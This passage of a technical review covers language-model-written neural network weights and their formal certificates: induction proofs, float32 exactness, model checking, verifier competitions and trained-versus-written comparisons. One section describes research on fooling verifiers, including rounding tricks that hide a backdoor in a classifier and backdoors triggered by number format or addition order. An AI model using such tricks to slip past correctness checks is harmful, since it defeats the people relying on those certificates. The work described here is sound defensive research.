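**Local induction.** The shortest-path network also has to work for inputs of unlimited size. It gives each point of a graph a closeness score, which starts at 4,096 for the source and 0 everywhere else. In every round, each point v updates its score c(v) to

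max(c(v), largest value of c(u) − w(u, v) among its neighbours u),

where w(u, v) is the length of the connecting edge, a whole number from 1 to 5. A neighbour at distance 3 from the source gets a score of 4,093 after one round, and a point 5 further on gets 4,088 after two. Subtracting that from 4,096 gives the correct distance, 8.

The network computes the maximum of two numbers c and m as relu(c) + relu(m − c). The checker confirms that this works for each of the finitely many pairs of whole numbers that can occur. The rest of the proof is by induction. If the scores after t rounds are correct for paths of at most t edges, the next update makes them correct for paths of at most t + 1 edges, in a graph of any shape. With enough rounds, the output is therefore the true distance or 4,096, whichever is smaller.

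This proof also shows that the network fails on distances above 4,096, returning 4,096 for all of them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues predicted that on a path whose edges all have length 5, the first error would come at edge 820, where the distance is 4,100, and it did. The network had passed every earlier test on graphs of up to 200 points, but those tests could not have found the error because no distance in such a graph can exceed 199 × 5 = 995.

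Random tests can also miss errors that affect only a few inputs. Of the 42 harmful weight changes that such tests missed, 29 were in the routing network, where one unit may handle a tiny share of the addresses, and 12 were in the card-number network. The tests missed none in the arithmetic network. The certificates were correct for every change.

### Thirty new specifications

Bhattacharjee and colleagues generated 30 new specifications with random details, because fifteen existing networks cannot show how often a language model gets the weights right. Ten were for checksums, ten for routing tables, five for calendars with invented months and leap years, and five for tax schedules. A fresh session of Claude Opus 5.5 wrote each network. It could use Python to calculate constants from the specification, but it was not allowed to run the network or write tests, and its first submission was final.

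Twenty-five of the 30 first submissions were exact, and each has a certificate that proves it. The other five, the tax schedules, came within cents of the correct amount. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had expected mistakes in constants, as in the original calendar network, but found none. Judging by the logs, this seems to be because the sessions calculated their constants from the specification instead of writing them from memory.

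The success rate depends on which language model writes the network. Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller model with openly available weights, passed 23 of the 30 specifications under the same scoring rules, which accept a tax error of up to a dollar. It failed all five calendar specifications. With more room for reasoning and a chance to fix Python errors, it passed 25. The specifications are familiar kinds of problems, so these rates may not carry over to unusual ones.

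A certificate limits the harm from an unreliable writer's errors, but it depends on the checking software and the encoded specification being correct. In this experiment, a session of a model from the same family as the writers wrote the generator, the scoring program and the reference solutions. If that session and the writers had misread a rule in the same way, a wrong network could have passed. This is unlikely because the specifications were explicit formulas and tables, but it would be a serious risk with a vaguer description.

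### Why the checks take so little computation

The difficulty of verifying a network depends more on how many combinations of hidden values it can produce than on whether its weights are small whole numbers. Verification stays NP-hard even when the weights take only three different values. A network that encodes a 3-SAT formula may produce a different combination of hidden values for nearly every assignment of true and false, whereas the card-number network produces only 145 combinations from 10¹⁶ inputs.

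Bhattacharjee and colleagues attribute this to the way a language model writes weights. It plans what each unit should do and leaves unneeded weights at zero, so the Sudoku network has only 2,674 non-zero parameters out of 177,878. The plan also gives the network structure that the checker can look for, such as a running total or a template. Small whole numbers also help by keeping the arithmetic exact and making it easy to go from the proof to float32.

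The networks in the study have these features, but weight-space programming does not guarantee them. If a language model wrote dense weights with many decimal places, the checker would still have to solve the general verification problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also did not certify any transformers.

### Model checking for policies

A network that controls something over time may have no single correct output for each input. The user cares whether the network achieves the goal, possibly in an environment that involves chance. Gross therefore specifies the probability of an outcome and checks it with the probabilistic model checker Storm.

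The environment is a Markov decision process, which lists the possible states, the actions available in each, and the probability of every next state. Once a network has chosen an action for each state, only chance remains. If P(s, s′) is the probability of moving from s to s′ under the network's action, the probability p(s) of eventually reaching the goal satisfies

p(s) = Σ P(s, s′) p(s′),

with p = 1 at the goal and p = 0 wherever the goal is out of reach. The software starts in the initial state, runs the network there, adds the states that can follow, and continues until no new ones appear. Storm then computes the probability for this whole system, up to a small numerical error, instead of estimating it from simulated runs.

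Gross used three environments: a slippery frozen lake with holes, a taxi that must refuel between jobs, and a simple stock market. Each of the two language models wrote three networks for each environment. All 18 networks reached the highest probability of success that any policy can achieve, at the first step, before the language model had received any feedback from the model checker. That probability is 1 for the taxi and the stock market, and about 0.82 for the lake.

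Storm also computed the best actions in every state, but a network's average agreement with them across states can be misleading. Two of DeepSeek's taxi networks chose a best action in only 39% of the states but still completed both jobs with probability 1, because their errors were in states that did not affect the result.

The opposite happened with a stricter requirement, under which the taxi must complete both jobs and, until then, never carry a passenger while it has fewer than 4 units of fuel. One network met this requirement with probability 1, although it chose a best action in only 37.9% of the states. Gross's software then gave the language model the states where the network was wrong and prompted it to repair the network. Accuracy rose to 98.4%, but the probability of meeting the requirement fell to 0. Accuracy counts all states equally, including those the taxi never visits. After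 one round of feedback from the model checker, the language model restored the probability to 1.

The guarantee covers only the task that Gross specified. He checked the six networks written for two taxi jobs on a task with three. Four still succeeded with probability 1, while the other two never completed the third job. Their certificates for two jobs remained correct but did not cover the states after the second job.

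The method also needs a complete model of the environment that is small enough to explore. Gross's largest had 16,496 states. A real tractor has no such list of states. Oksanen (2026), in *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller*, had GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable write a 253-parameter network that steers a tractor along a path. The language models could request 25 simulated evaluations, and both produced a working controller starting from all-zero weights.

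Oksanen checked the networks with control theory, replacing the tractor and controller with a linear approximation, and found that it behaved as the language models had stated. Such an analysis is reliable near the path, but it does not bound what happens after a large disturbance. The controllers also steered the real tractor without anyone having to intervene, with errors of the same order as those of a standard guidance method. The tests and the approximate model are good evidence that the controllers work under similar conditions, but this evidence is weaker than the certificates for card numbers or Sudoku grids.

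## From proofs about real numbers to the arithmetic of the machine

A computer stores only a fixed number of digits for each value, so the function M that it computes can differ from the function N that the derivation covers. For some networks, a short calculation proves that the two agree exactly, and for others it gives a bound δ on the difference.

### Rounding and the order of addition

A float32 number is a whole number of at most 24 binary digits multiplied by a power of two, with a sign. Every whole number up to 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 has this form, but 16,777,217 does not, so the computer rounds it to a neighbour. It also rounds 0.01 to a number about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ smaller.

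Because of rounding, the result of a sum can depend on the order of operations. In float32, computing 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ from left to right gives 0, because 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴, but doing the subtraction first gives 1. Different processors and software libraries may use different orders.

Even the five-unit controller can fail in this way. Its proof covers every pair of whole numbers, including f1 = 33,554,432 and f2 = 0, where the right action is b. In float32, h1 is exactly 33,554,430. The exact value of h2 is 33,554,429, which float32 cannot represent and rounds to 33,554,428. Since h3 and h4 are zero, the last unit computes h1 − h2 − 1. Evaluated from left to right, this gives 1, and the controller wrongly takes action a. If the computer subtracts the 1 from h1 first, that difference also rounds to 33,554,428. Subtracting h2 then gives 0, and the controller takes b.

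### A condition for exact sums

Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove a float-safety theorem that rules out such failures. Take a unit that computes z = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b, and suppose that every product and the bias are whole multiples of a step s, where s is a power of two such as 1 or 1/4. Add up the sizes of the terms, measured in steps:

A = (|w₁x₁| + … + |wₙxₙ| + |b|) / s.

If A is at most 2²⁴ for every unit and every input in the domain, float32 computes every partial sum exactly, in any order, and the running network equals the exact one. The theorem also requires that the machine round to the nearest representable number, that every operation use float32 or a finer format, and that the steps be neither too large nor too small for float32.

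Every partial sum is a whole number of steps, at most A in magnitude. Float32 can represent every such number exactly, so no rounding occurs. ReLU doesn't round either, so the outputs are multiples of the same step and the argument also applies to the next layer.

For example, suppose a unit has weights 0.75 and −0.5, a bias of 0.25, and two whole-number inputs between 0 and 1,000. With s = 1/4, the weights are 3 and −2 steps and the bias is 1 step, so A is at most 3,000 + 2,000 + 1 = 5,001, far below the limit. For the controller's last unit, A is h1 + h2 + h3 + h4 + 1, which is at most 29 if both features lie between 0 and 9. The theorem covers the controller as long as f1 + f2 is at most eight million.

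Terms that cancel still count towards A. The sum 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ equals 1, but its A is 2²⁵ + 1, so the theorem does not apply to it.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues used the theorem to extend most of their certificates from exact whole numbers to float32. Among the certified networks with inputs of fixed size, the largest A was about 2.1 million, an eighth of the limit. Another network computes each maze cell's distance from the goal, one step at a time. Its A grows by at most 12 per step, so the guarantee holds for 1,398,101 steps.

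The same reasoning gives a limit for Percepta's memory lookup, which has to distinguish scores of the form 2ij − j² that differ by only 1. With addresses up to n, the magnitudes of the two terms sum to at most 3n². Float32 therefore computes every score exactly for addresses up to 2,364, and float64, which has 53 bits of precision, does so for addresses up to about 54 million.

The theorem does not apply under some common settings. Software may switch to a coarser number format to save time, or compute a convolution (a layer that applies the same small set of weights at every position) by the Winograd or Fourier method. Both methods transform the numbers before multiplying them, so their intermediate results are not partial sums of the original terms.

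### An error bound for weights such as 0.01

Float32 stores 0.01 as 5,368,709 × 2⁻²⁹. An input of 4 is enough to make A exceed 2²⁴, so networks with such weights need an error bound instead.

A single rounding changes a number by at most a fraction u = 2⁻²⁴ of its size. If a unit adds n terms, including the bias, the roundings together change the result by at most γₙ = nu/(1 − nu) times the sum of the terms' sizes, in any order. Write h for a layer's exact outputs, ε for the bounds on their errors, and |W| for the weight matrix with every entry made positive. Bhattacharjee and colleagues then obtain the bounds for layer ℓ from those for the layer before:

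ε_ℓ = |W_ℓ| ε_(ℓ−1) + γₙ (|W_ℓ| (|h_(ℓ−1)| + ε_(ℓ−1)) + |b_ℓ|), with ε₀ = 0.

The first term carries earlier errors forward, much as the Lipschitz constants did for composed blocks, and the rest is new rounding error. If the network's exact output is further from a decision threshold than the final bound, the float32 decision is correct regardless of the order in which the numbers are added.

The $1.90 error bound for the 2024 tax network comes almost entirely from rounding during the computation. With the stored weights and exact arithmetic, the network's output is never off by more than $0.021, but rounding can add as much as $1.88. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran the network in PyTorch at every whole dollar, the error never exceeded $0.18. The bound is about ten times larger because it allows for any income, any order of addition, and rounding errors that all push in the same direction.

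Most of the lost precision comes from how the network separates single and joint filers. It uses different hidden units for each status. A bias of −30 keeps these units off, and the input for the filer's status adds 30 to cancel the bias in the matching units. Incomes enter in units of $100,000, and float32 numbers between 16 and 32 are 2⁻¹⁹ apart, which corresponds to $0.19. Rounding a value near 30 can therefore shift the income by almost ten cents before the network computes any tax.

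Large constants that cancel cause the same problem in Ritter's construction, where the network subtracts 1/t from a slightly smaller number. With t = 0.001, float32 numbers just below 1,000 are about 0.00006 apart, which hardly matters beside the approximation error. Reducing t to 0.000001 makes the formula a thousand times more accurate in exact arithmetic, but float32 numbers just below a million are 1/16 apart, so a single rounding can change the result by 0.03.

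### Coarser formats

Engineers often run networks in formats with fewer digits, which are faster and usually take less memory. TF32, a mode of some graphics processors, shortens the numbers before multiplying them but adds the products in float32.

| Format | Binary digits | Represents every whole number up to |
|---|---|---|
| float64 | 53 | about 9 × 10¹⁵ |
| float32 | 24 | 16,777,216 |
| float16 | 11 | 2,048 |
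| TF32, before multiplication | 11 | 2,048 |
| bfloat16 | 8 | 256 |

In the shortest-path network, the score should fall from 4,096 to 4,091 after a first edge of length 5. Float16 can represent only even numbers in this range, so it rounds the score to 4,092 and the network reports a distance of 4. Bfloat16 can represent only multiples of 16 there, so the score rounds to 4,096 and the network reports a distance of 0.

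The maze network fails later. In a long corridor, one of its running totals grows by 3 per step and at step 684 reaches 2,049, the first whole number that float16 cannot represent. In bfloat16 the total is first wrong at step 88, when it should be 261. Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured the first wrong distances at these same steps. They had predicted only that the failures would come between steps 512 and 700 in float16 and between steps 64 and 90 in bfloat16, and they worked out the exact cause afterwards.

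TF32 is easy to overlook because it can be a default setting. In *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents*, Lehmann (2026) had language models write networks that play unpublished games. When he ran 60 of them with PyTorch's default TF32 convolutions, 11 made different decisions than in full float32, on 355 of 3,666 steps. He attributes this to large multipliers and exact cancellations in the written weights. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) point out that trained networks usually tolerate such changes better because training itself is noisy. Language models, for instance, commonly run in bfloat16, which restricts the exact circuits a designer can insert into them.

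### False certificates for trained networks

However, tolerance to rounding does not prove that a network is correct. Many tools that verify trained networks also assume exact arithmetic on real numbers. They usually check robustness, meaning that a classifier gives the same label to every image within a distance ε of a given image.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, trained two image classifiers and checked them with MIPVerify, a tool designed to either prove robustness or find a counterexample. They darkened a test image until MIPVerify barely certified it. Then they took the permitted image closest to a change of label and altered it by tiny random amounts. They tried this with 32 images for each classifier and five ways of computing the convolutions. In 82 of the 320 cases they found an image that refuted the certificate,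 and 32 of these used the Winograd method.

An attacker who chooses the weights can use rounding to mislead a verifier. Zombori and colleagues designed a network in which one unit adds ω, −ω and 1, where ω is at least 2⁵⁴. The running network adds the 1 last and gets 1, but the solver inside MIPVerify loses the 1 to rounding and gets 0. MIPVerify therefore missed the behaviour that this unit switches on, with all three solvers they tried and at every setting of the simple version. To make the attack harder to notice, they spread ω over 20 or 50 layers as a product of ordinary-looking weights. They also used the unit to give a handwritten-digit classifier a backdoor that is activated by slightly brightening a corner pixel. The attacking network's weights are analytically derived too, so a customer cannot trust weights merely because someone designed them by hand.

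Szász and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors triggered by the machine's number format or order of addition rather than by the input. A slide presentation from Continental (2026) explains how sums can reveal the format or order. For example, float64 returns 2⁵³ for (2⁵³ + 1) + 1 but 2⁵³ + 2 for (1 + 1) + 2⁵³. Even careful interval analysis can miss this difference. If it adds in the second order, it returns a range that contains only 2⁵³ + 2, but a machine that adds in the first order returns 2⁵³. The researchers have since built a verifier that allows for different orders.

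Even a certifier with a machine-checked proof can issue false certificates. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested one that computes in exact fractions and so makes no rounding errors of its own. For three normally trained float32 networks, his search found false certificates only at distances of up to about 0.000002, which are smaller than the distances people normally use.

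Murray then added a million to every unit in the last hidden layer of the digit classifier and subtracted the effect in the output layer. In real arithmetic the two changes almost cancel, but in float32 they leave large rounding errors, for the same reason as the tax network's −30 and +30. The classifier's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. For 24 of those, Murray found a nearby image that the classifier labeled differently.

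His remedy is to bound the rounding error at every input within the distance ε and subtract it from the safety margin. In float32, this only slightly reduces the share of test images both correctly classified and certified for the original digit classifier, from 95.40% to 95.31%. For a harder image task the share falls from 35.95% to 27.52%, and in float16 the method certifies nothing. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) instead verifies the network's floating-point program directly. According to Murray, this approach is still practical only for small networks.

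### Why small whole-number weights help

The proof must therefore hold in the machine's arithmetic for derived and trained networks alike, but this is easier to achieve for some weights than for others. A trained weight typically uses all 24 digits, so its product with another such number can have 48 digits, and the machine has to round almost every product. An error bound is then usually the best available guarantee. Small whole numbers and short binary fractions need only a few digits, which leaves room for the sums to grow without rounding.

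Trained networks can get some of the same benefit. Jia and Rinard suggest restricting weights and activations to multiples of fixed steps coarse enough that rounding each result to the nearest multiple removes any error. But this changes the network, and developers then have to train it under that restriction.

Small whole-number weights are not enough, because the sizes of the inputs, constants and intermediate results also matter. In Lehmann's networks with a fixed architecture, 97% of the written weights were zero, and 86% of the others were small whole numbers or powers of two, yet some of the networks still failed in TF32. A designer can often choose the constants to suit the format. The proof of the float-safety theorem also works for float16 if 2¹¹ replaces 2²⁴. In the shortest-path network, A is at most 5 more than twice the starting score, so a starting score of 1,021 instead of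 4,096 would make the network exact in float16 for distances up to 1,021.

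## What guarantees can gradient-trained networks get?

Gradient-trained networks can have certificates even though training leaves no derivation behind, because a certificate needs only the finished weights. Since 2020, the developers of verification tools have compared them in a yearly competition. The 2025 competition had 8 teams and 25 benchmarks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*), and the 2026 competition had 13 tools and 30 benchmarks (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). Each benchmark is a set of instances, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit.

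### How the tools work

A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it always ends with either a proof or a counterexample. Checking every combination of on and off ReLUs is complete but slow, so current tools avoid checking most combinations individually by computing bounds that cover many at once.

Bollig's network for the larger of two numbers, relu(x1 − x2) + relu(x2) − relu(−x2), shows how interval analysis can give a loose bound. Suppose both inputs lie between 0 and 1 and the tool has to prove that the output never exceeds 1. Interval analysis gives the first two units the range [0, 1] and the third the value 0, so its upper bound on the output is 2. This is too high because interval analysis bounds each unit separately, even though the first unit can be large only when x2 is small.

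Linear bound propagation keeps track of this by bounding each unit with a linear function of the inputs instead of a number. If the input z of a ReLU can lie anywhere between a negative number l and a positive number u, then

αz ≤ relu(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l) for any α between 0 and 1.

The upper bound is the straight line joining the two ends of the ReLU's graph. Here z = x1 − x2 lies between −1 and 1, so the first unit is at most (x1 − x2 + 1)/2. The second unit is always x2 and the third is always 0. The output is therefore at most (x1 + x2 + 1)/2, and so at most 1.5, which is better than 2 but still not a proof.

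Splitting into cases completes the proof. Only the first ReLU could be either on or off, so the proof needs two cases instead of the eight possible for three ReLUs. The output is x1 − x2 + x2 = x1 if the first ReLU is on and x2 if it is off, and neither exceeds 1.

The winner in 2026, α,β-CROWN, combines these steps on a graphics processor. CROWN is the basic method for computing linear bounds. The α version searches for the best slopes α by gradient ascent. If x1 is at least 0.5 in the example, the slope α = 0 gives only the lower bound x2, which can be 0, while α = 1 gives the lower bound x1 and therefore the true minimum, 0.5. The β version uses the condition that defines a case, such as x1 ≥ x2, when computing bounds for that case.

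SMT solvers, such as the one that certified the chess network, organise the cases differently. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, treats the state of each ReLU as a true-or-false variable. When it finds that a partial combination of states cannot lead to a violation, it records a clause excluding that combination, so it does not have to refute the same combination again in another branch.

Most tools also look for a counterexample by following the slope of the output from some starting input towards a violation. One deliberately simple entry used only this search and linear bounds, without splitting. It settled 1,551 of the 3,373 instances in the main track, while α,β-CROWN settled 3,164.

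### What they proved in 2026

Of those 3,164 instances, α,β-CROWN proved 1,982 and refuted 1,182 with a counterexample. The table shows its results on some of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Property | Instances | Proved | Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone controller | 275 | Stability | 80 | 68 | 12 |
| Safety certificates | 1,000 to 4,000 | Safety in every state of a bounded region | 12 | 6 | 6 |
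| 3-SAT formulas | 100 to 35,000 | Formula has no solution | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Same label near an image | 200 | 123 | 0 |
| Aircraft taxiing | 203,000 | Output close to a linear model | 60 | 59 | 1 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Same label near an image | 200 | 127 | 33 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | Same label near an image | 18 | 18 | 0 |

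The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. Instances with the largest network were not difficult, while 77 with the small transformers remained unsolved. The number of undecided ReLUs matters more. One benchmark makes old instances harder by rewriting their networks to have more undecided ReLUs while computing the same function. The aircraft collision networks have up to 2^300 combinations of ReLU states, but α,β-CROWN proved each of the first fourteen properties on the list in under 2.5 seconds. It also settled every 3-SAT instance, with formulas of up to 100 variables, even though 3-SAT is NP-complete.

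Image classifiers often need special training before a tool can prove much about them, and this training lowers their accuracy. One CIFAR-10 network labels 83.5% of the test images correctly. For 66.0% of the test images, the label is correct and α,β-CROWN can prove that it stays the same when every pixel value changes by up to 2/255. For a network of the same design trained for changes of up to 8/255, these figures fall to 57.2% and 35.5%.

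The proofs also depend on the tools being correct. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but the answer "proved" usually comes without a proof that another program could check. The organisers notice a false proof only if a rival tool finds a counterexample. They recorded 94 answers from NeuralSAT that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and one from α,β-CROWN. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had none, although its developers had an AI coding assistant write it in two months. On the vision transformers, the tool ACT reported a proof for all 200 instances. No rival refuted any, but the benchmark's designers had removed images with easily found counterexamples, so a false proof could easily have gone unnoticed. Ladner and colleagues name checkable proofs as a long-term goal for the competition.

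### Properties and whole functions

Most of these proofs establish much less than deriving a target function does. Robustness near an image does not mean the label is right, since a classifier that gives every image the same label is perfectly robust. The limit for the vision transformers, a change of 1/255, is one brightness level in an ordinary digital image. The proof also covers only the neighbourhoods of the chosen test images.

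The control benchmarks cover more, including safety certificates, which are trained functions that mark some states of a system as safe. The verifier has to prove two statements for every state in a bounded region: a marked state meets the safety constraint, and the state that follows a marked state is also marked. If both hold, then by induction a system that starts in a marked state stays safe for as long as it runs.

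For the drone, the corresponding function is a Lyapunov function V, an energy-like quantity that must fall at every step. Each instance requires a proof of stability in a ring of states where V lies between two given values. The designers replaced the equations of flight with a small trained network that approximates them, so that the problem would involve only ReLUs. The proofs therefore apply to that approximation, and the real drone may behave differently. Many different controllers would be stable, so stability does not determine which function the controller computes.

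However, the same tools can compare a network with a target function if the target is written in a form the tools accept. In the taxiing benchmark, a trained network steers an aircraft using four inputs, and the target is a piecewise linear model of the network. For each region of inputs, the tool has to prove that the network's output stays within a given margin of the model's linear formula. If the regions cover the whole domain, these proofs bound the worst-case error, as Yarotsky's derivation does for squaring. The method needs such a target and few enough inputs to keep the regions manageable.

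### Proofs based on a network's mechanism

For transformers, understanding how the weights work can shorten a proof that covers every possible input. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Jason Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to return the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. There are 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million, which is few enough for a computer to try them all. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of them.

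All the networks work in roughly the same way. A single attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller, and copies what it attends to. For the list 40, 39, 39, 39, the 40 gets about 53% of the attention.

The first shortcut relies on the attention head's output being a weighted average, so a mixture of several smaller numbers cannot cause a larger error than the worst of them would alone. If the network is right on every list made from the maximum, the last number and one other number, it is also right on every list that mixes several other numbers. The number of cases to check then grows with the cube of the vocabulary size instead of the fourth power. This proof takes about four million times less computation than trying every input, and guarantees an average accuracy of 95.3%.

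Shorter proofs have to treat parts of the network separately, which loses information. Suppose one part contributes y to a score and another contributes −y, where y lies between 0 and 10. The sum is always 0, but the separate minimums, 0 and −10, add up to −10. Jason Gross and colleagues reduce this loss by moving the average effect of y from one part to the other before taking minimums. This raises the accuracy guaranteed by their fastest type of proof from 35% to 70%.

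A related problem remained unsolved. The matrices for the embeddings, queries and keys each have a simple main component plus a small remainder without visible structure. In practice, the remainders hardly matter. But a proof that approximates each matrix separately must assume that the remainders combine in the worst possible way, which makes the error bound orders of magnitude too large and reduces the guaranteed accuracy to almost nothing. This happened in a network with a single attention layer and no feed-forward layers, and a larger network has many more matrices to combine.

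*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method as a test of explanations, because a more faithful account of the mechanism gives a better bound for the same amount of computation. The method gives a weaker guarantee about the function than the certificates for written networks do. A guarantee of 95.3% accuracy allows nearly 800,000 wrong answers and does not identify them. Most of these networks sometimes fail to return the maximum, so it is usually impossible to prove that they always return it.

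### Recovering a program from the weights

Another approach is to turn trained weights into a program, the reverse of what Tracr does. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) presents a two-step method for doing this with small transformers trained on tasks such as sorting and copying.

The first step is exact if a fixed linear map can replace each of the transformer's layer normalisations, which rescale a vector according to the spread of its entries. Huang and colleagues prove that, under this condition, a program in a dialect of RASP computes the same function as the network, and they show how to obtain the program from the weights. However, the program can be enormous because it has a separate variable for every path through the network. For a four-layer transformer that finds the most frequent character in a string,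 it has 16,201,616 lines.

The second step removes the parts that seem to have no effect on the predictions and replaces others with standard operations. For this network, three lines remain, which compute how often each character occurs, use these frequencies as scores and choose the character with the highest score. For a network that copies strings without repeated characters, the method finds the rule "find where the current character occurred earlier, and output the character after it".

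The method worked for all eight algorithmic tasks on which a network trained on strings of up to 50 characters also handled strings of up to 150. It worked for 9 of 14 formal languages with the same property, and never for networks that failed on longer strings. But Huang and colleagues count a program as successful if its predictions match the network's on at least 90% of randomly chosen inputs. Unlike the exact translation, the short program has no proof, so it is only a candidate specification. Somebody would still have to bound its disagreement with the network on the remaining inputs.

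### Trained networks with a complete proof

A designer can also restrict the network before training so that a complete check is possible afterwards. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2024), in *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*, trained networks to carry out standard algorithms on graphs, such as Dijkstra's method for shortest paths. They imposed three restrictions:

- Every node and edge is always in one of a small number of states.
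- At each step, a node receives a message from exactly one neighbour, the one with the highest attention score.
- Quantities such as distances are stored separately. They can break ties between neighbours, and the states determine whether the network keeps them, increases them by one or passes them on.

A node's next state therefore depends only on its current state and the message, which have finitely many combinations. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova checked each combination against the algorithm, and also checked that the attention scores favour the right neighbour for every pair of states. If each step is correct, induction shows that the network follows the algorithm on a graph of any size. This certificate has the same form as the one for the written shortest-path network, but the weights here came from gradient training.

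The networks were trained on graphs of at most 16 nodes and made no mistakes on graphs of 1,600 nodes. In breadth-first search, which explores a graph in order of distance, an earlier design without the restrictions got 98.5% of the nodes right on the largest graphs but got none of those graphs completely right.

These results show that some trained networks can be proved correct as whole functions. However, the training data must contain the algorithm's intermediate steps, and the original algorithm determines how many steps the network runs. The restrictions also rule out some operations, such as averaging over all neighbours in one step. Training is not guaranteed to succeed, but the check afterwards shows whether it did.

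### The same architectures, written and trained

Most networks are trained on inputs and outputs alone. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined what such training misses by training networks for ten of the tasks that a language model had solved by writing weights. They used the same architectures and versions four times as wide, tried several learning rates and other settings, and trained with the best settings three times. The networks whose weights the language model wrote score 100% on all the tests in this table.

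| Task | Training data | Score of the trained networks |
|---|---|---|
| Card-number checksum | 10.2 million numbers | 49.3% to 51.0% (guessing gives 50%) |
| Roman numerals, 1,000 and above | Numerals from 1 to 999 | 0% |
| Roman numerals, random selection | Other numerals from the same range | 95.8% to 97.3% |
| Weekday, other centuries | Dates from 1900 to 2099 | 6.7% to 15.4% (guessing gives 14.3%) |
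| Chess check | 20,000 positions | 88.9% to 89.1% |
| Address routing | 3,000 packets | 98.2% to 98.5% |
| Sudoku validity | Fresh grids for 30,000 steps | 100% |

The failures have different causes. For routing, the trained networks seem only to have lacked data, since earlier runs with ten to a hundred times as much reached 100%. Bhattacharjee and colleagues withdrew their claim that gradient training could not find the Sudoku rule after these runs. However, the 100% is a test result, not a guarantee. The certificate for the written Sudoku network compares its weights with a template, which trained weights would not be expected to match.

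**Inputs that are never active.** The first of their two theorems explains the calendar result. The slope of the loss for a first-layer weight equals that weight's input times a factor from the rest of the network. If the input is 0 in every training example, the slope is always 0, so the weight keeps its random starting value, apart from any routine shrinking of all weights. More data of the same kind does not help. The calendar network has separate inputs for the digits of the century, and those for the 1700s, for example, are always 0 in dates from 1900 to 2099. The theorem holds for most common training methods, but not for one way of combining the Adam optimiser with weight shrinking.

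Presenting the century as a single number avoids this problem, because the input is then active in training, but the score on other centuries fell to between 0.6% and 2.9%. The second part of the theorem describes the underlying difficulty, which affects every learning method. Suppose two tax schedules agree up to $600,000, above which one charges 35% and the other 45%. A learner trained only on incomes up to $500,000 gets the same examples from both, so it can't distinguish them. At $1 million the schedules differ by $40,000, so the learner's expected error there is at least $20,000 for one of them.

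The theorem does not cover the Roman numerals, because the input for M is active in the training data, where M occurs as part of CM in numerals from 900 to 999. The training data has no numerals that start with M, and no theorem covers the trained networks' failure on them.

**Checksums with almost no gradient signal.** The second theorem concerns a family of rules like the Luhn rule for card numbers, which differ only in the positions they double. If the digits are random, knowing 15 of the 16 does not help predict whether the number is valid, because the missing digit makes every remainder equally likely. A network therefore cannot make partial progress by learning about a few digits first.

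The rules' answers are also almost uncorrelated. If two rules differ in 8 of the 16 positions, the correlation between their answers is about 0.0000014. Bhattacharjee and colleagues deduce that the slope of the loss is nearly the same whichever rule in a well-separated family produced the labels. The differences in slope shrink exponentially with the number of digits, so the slope contains almost no information that training could use to find which positions to double.

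The theorem concerns the family as a whole and random digits, while the main experiment used one fixed rule and an equal mix of valid and invalid numbers, so the theorem does not quite prove that training must fail on card numbers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore call the result consistent with the theorem. They repeated the training with random digits, and the networks still did no better than chance.

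The examples do contain enough information to find the rule. For 16-digit numbers, the family has only 2¹⁶ = 65,536 rules, and a wrong one accepts a random valid number at most about one time in five. A program that tried them all would almost certainly identify the right rule from ten valid card numbers. It would have a large advantage, because its author would have limited its search to the right kind of rule.

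The language model had an even larger advantage, since it read the complete rule, while the trained networks saw only examples. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out this asymmetry. Their comparison measures what is lost by learning from examples when a specification exists, so it does not apply to tasks without one. The experiments on graph algorithms suggest that the information available in training matters more than the method of setting weights. When the training data included every intermediate step of the algorithm, gradient training produced networks that Rodionov and Prokhorenkova could prove correct. They also trained networks on breadth-first search without those steps, and none got everything right, even on the validation data.

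## How size, dimension and missing specifications limit construction

Most networks that designers have derived or written so far have few inputs, run short programs, or follow rules that someone could state in full. Construction may fail for other functions because they have too many inputs, because they need too large a program or too many facts, or because nobody can write them down. A larger network can hold a longer program, but it helps little with many inputs and not at all when the specification is missing.

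### The number of inputs

The eight-piece squaring network gets its weights from the values of x² at nine grid points. With nine points along each axis, a function of two inputs needs 81 values and a function of six inputs needs 9⁶ = 531,441. A 28 by 28 pixel image has 784 inputs and would need about 10⁷⁴⁸ values.

The Neural Engineering Framework (NEF) avoids the grid by drawing its neurons at random and then solving for their decoders. Nicola, Tripp and Scott (2016), in *Obtaining Arbitrary Prescribed Mean Field Dynamics for Recurrently Coupled Networks*, replace the solve with a formula. They write the output as an average over N random neurons and choose decoders that make this average approach the target as N grows. For example, take x² between 0 and 1 and ReLU units relu(x − a), with each a drawn uniformly from the same range. Every decoder is then 2/N, because

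(1/N) Σ 2 relu(x − a_i) → ∫₀ˣ 2(x − a) da = x².

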